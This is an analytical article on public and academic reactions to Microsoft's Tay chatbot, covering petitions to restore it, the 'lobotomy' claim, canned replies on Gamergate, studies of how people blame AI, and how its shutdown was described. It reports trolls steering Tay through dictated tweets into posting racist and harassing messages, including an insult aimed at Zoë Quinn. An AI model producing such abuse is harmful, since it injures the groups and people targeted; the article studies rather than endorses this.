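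Several writers argued more directly that Tay had no mind. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) grants that Tay could recognise and associate patterns but argues that its algorithms could not give it "an epistemology", roughly, a way of judging what it knew. Best Practice AI quotes Louis Rosenberg, the founder of the company Unanimous AI, comparing Tay to a parrot that picks up bad words in a seedy bar. Consistent with this comparison, Tay gave two completely different opinions of Caitlyn Jenner in a single conversation, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

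Nothing known about Tay gives reason to think that it felt anything, though nobody can prove from the outside that a program feels nothing, and Microsoft never published Tay's full design. The petition's free-speech argument is further weakened because much of what Tay posted was other people's speech. Users dictated many of the worst tweets, and comedians wrote some of the jokes.

Not everyone who wanted Tay back appealed to its rights. In the 20 April magazine column *Leith on life*, Leith (2016) argued that Microsoft owed it "to the world" to put the bot back online, an argument that does not require Tay to be sentient.

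### The "lobotomy"

Some of Tay's fans thought that Microsoft had damaged the bot before shutting it down. They complained that the company's changes had removed Tay's ability to learn and evolve, according to Know Your Meme, and some called the changes censorship. One version of the complaint was that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Tay, which then "became a feminist". The author Oliver Campbell argued on Twitter that Tay had worked fine to begin with. Other users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

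Wikipedia's article on Tay credited that wording to Silicon Beat, a technology news site, until a reader pointed out on 8 April 2016 that Silicon Beat was quoting another site, SocialHax. An editor called FallingGravity concluded that the words seemed to come from a comment on the SocialHax article by somebody who had only watched what Tay did. FallingGravity wrote on Wikipedia that Microsoft might have taken manual control of Tay rather than "lobotomized" it, and added, "Since we don't really know I think it's best to leave it unspoken." FallingGravity removed the quotation that same day, when the article was featured on Wikipedia's main page.

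The commenter had probably noticed something real. Users had been trying to teach Tay to support Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in video games. The Washington Post reproduced two of Tay's tweets from 23 March. It presented one, "i think i do", as a result of these efforts. The other reads "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." Tay sent almost the same words to several people who asked about Gamergate. The newspaper inferred that Tay's team had begun steering the bot back to its intended behavior.

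Gizmodo looked at the same replies and thought Tay seemed "hard-wired" to reject Gamergate. This fits Ars Technica's report that Tay gave canned answers on certain hot topics, such as Eric Garner's death. If Gizmodo was right, the Gamergate reply was also canned, and nobody needed to intervene that day to produce it.

The near-identical wording makes a canned reply more likely than live typing. A person would probably vary the sentences more, and Tay tweeted too fast for staff to keep up. A small set of stored answers would produce this repetition.

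It is harder to say when somebody stored them. The Washington Post's account implies that Tay changed its position during the day, which would mean that staff added the reply after the trolls arrived. But "i think i do" doesn't mention Gamergate. A rule triggered by that word in a user's message could have missed a question containing an abbreviation or just "it", so both tweets could have come from the same unchanged system. The tweet IDs would show which tweet came first. If it was the rejection, the tweets would no longer support the claim that Tay changed its position.

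Either way, Tay had a prepared answer on Gamergate by the end of 23 March. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, an essay on what Microsoft could have done differently, overlooks this when it lists Gamergate among the topics that Tay's minders should have blacklisted quickly. The prepared answer did not work very well. Another user prompted Tay to insult Zoë Quinn, a game designer and frequent target of Gamergate. Quinn posted a screenshot and wrote, "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me."

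Adding a fixed answer on one subject is very different from a lobotomy, since it leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The fans' claim that Tay lost its ability to learn is also hard to support. Thomas searched for reused phrases and found none, which suggests that Tay may never have learned much from its users.

### Trolls, society and the "first AI"

In another version of the story, trolls or "we" killed the first AI by showing it what people are like. The idea that Tay was humanity's victim was common on Twitter at the time. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes and found two broad reactions.

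Some users saw Tay as a victim that reflected the dark side of human behaviour. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but that if the village is Twitter, the child becomes a "vulgar, racist, junkie troll". Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, or to the Marvel villain Ultron. Neff and Nagy don't say how many people held each view. They also selected tweets that discussed Tay's personality, so they would have missed people who thought of Tay as ordinary software and said nothing about its character. In the sample tweets they print, users blame people for what Tay became, and no one mentions its death.

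News coverage gave a similar account. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories in Spanish and English from newspapers and technology sites. Three people sorted the stories by who was held responsible and who was presented as harmed, and the three sets of decisions agreed closely.

| What the story did | Share of the 56 stories |
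|---|---|
| Held Twitter users responsible | 40% |
| Held Microsoft responsible | 17% |
| Presented Tay as a harmed human being or "baby robot" | 33% |
| Presented the groups Tay had insulted as harmed | 12% |

In the typical story, as Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues summarize it, malicious users attacked a feeble and vulnerable chatbot, which its designer then had to disconnect. By their percentages, about 18 stories treated the bot as the victim, and about seven treated the women, Jewish people, black people and others it had abused as victims. They argue that this suited Microsoft, which had blamed a coordinated attack. The sample is small, and they give its period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week's reports. The figures may therefore describe later retellings better than the breaking news.

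Psychologists have tested whether treating an AI as a person shifts blame away from its maker. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled black people as gorillas. None of the scenarios was about Microsoft's Tay. Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, then divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. With each extra point of perceived mind, the AI's share rose by about 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3.

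These results were only correlations, so Joo followed them with experiments. In one, some of the 163 participants read a description that gave an AI a height, a dog and a favourite film. These details raised its average mind rating from 2.31 to 3.03, which is still low on a seven-point scale. Joo named this AI Tay but described it as a tall thirty-year-old man who liked hiking. Across the studies, people who saw more of a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it.

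Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven events from the news and varied whether the AI did anything wrong. When it did, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but no more to the organisation, the programmer or the users. Only 43.5 per cent were sure in those cases that a moral violation had occurred.

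People often sound more sceptical when they explain their judgements. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants denied agency to AIs more often than to humans and saw AIs as programmed. In the survey for *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), the most common explanation, at 39 per cent, was that chatbots are just code and can't act independently. Yet the same participants gave chatbots a moderate average score for agency. Someone could therefore tweet sympathy for Tay, or even sign a petition to free it, and still say when asked that it was only a program.

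As for who was responsible, Neff and Nagy propose the term "symbiotic agency", meaning that people and a bot produce an action together that neither could have produced alone. This describes the dictated tweets well, since a user supplied the words and Microsoft supplied the program and the account that posted them. But it doesn't settle who should answer for the result. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues address that question by separating responsibility, which everyone involved shares, from accountability, the duty to explain and justify what happened. They argue that users must account for the messages they sent to Tay, but that only Microsoft must account for the messages Tay posted.

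Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, reached a similar conclusion the week it happened. She was replying to Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency. Bryson answered that moral agency is only a tiny part of agency, meaning that a bot can act without being to blame. She thought Microsoft should have known better than to release Tay as it did, but gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

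Microsoft alone decided to switch Tay off, whoever was to blame for the tweets. The trolls could not have done so, and those who enjoyed the game had no reason to want it to end. Microsoft had other options, such as disabling the repeat function and leaving Tay online, but that would not have stopped the offensive tweets that Tay wrote without being told what to say.

Tay wasn't the first AI either, or even the first chatbot. ELIZA was about fifty years older, and in 1972 it talked with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Elbot later persuaded three of twelve judges in a competition that it was human. Microsoft's own Xiaoice had been talking to the public since 2014.

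Tay was also not the first AI to pick up bad language. According to a 2016 Washington Post article about earlier offensive bots, a researcher fed IBM's question-answering system Watson all of Urban Dictionary, a slang website. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and used a swear word in a test. IBM's team removed the dictionary but kept Watson.

### What Microsoft switched off

Writers differed on whether to describe the shutdown as a death. The Los Angeles Times wrote in a headline that Microsoft "kills" the chatbot, and Ars Technica wrote two days later that Tay "gets autopsied". SiliconANGLE wrote that Microsoft had "muzzled" its bot, and The Washington Post wrote that Tay was "taking a break". The website Ftrain (2016) called Tay "temporarily dead" and compared its replies to a busy signal.

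Most claims that Tay was killed were figures of speech. People often talk about killing a product or a program, and readers don't imagine a victim. The metaphor becomes misleading when a writer combines it with the sign-off, because the tweet then reads as the words of someone dying. The metaphor can also persist for years. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes Tay's design as a threat to "its own existence", when the risk was to its place on Twitter.

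Microsoft ended public access to Tay on 24 March. The software still worked, since Microsoft was testing it on 30 March when it accidentally let the bot back onto Twitter. The account also stayed up after both shutdowns, and at the end of April it still had about 93,000 tweets and 189,000 followers, according to Neff and Nagy.

Some academic accounts present the second run as a deliberate relaunch. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* describes Microsoft releasing a "patched" version, watching it fail in the same way and taking it offline permanently. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also describe a renewed version, which they date to three days after the removal instead of six. These accounts make the final shutdown look like a considered decision after a second trial. Microsoft's statement that it had activated Tay by mistake does not support that version.

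Microsoft continued to speak of bringing Tay back, as Lee had in his apology. After the second run, it told CNBC that Tay would stay offline while it made adjustments. Bloomberg reported that the company intended to release Tay again once it could make the bot safe. On 30 March, within hours of the second run, Microsoft presented its plans for chatbots at Build, its annual developer conference. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said there that the company wanted technology to get "the best of humanity and not the worst".

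Microsoft never brought Tay back as promised, and in December 2016 it released another chatbot, Zo. Microsoft did eventually kill Tay in the everyday business sense, but it did so by letting that promise lapse months after the headlines. It does not seem to have said when it gave up on the return, or whether it deleted Tay's software, stored it or used parts of it in Zo.
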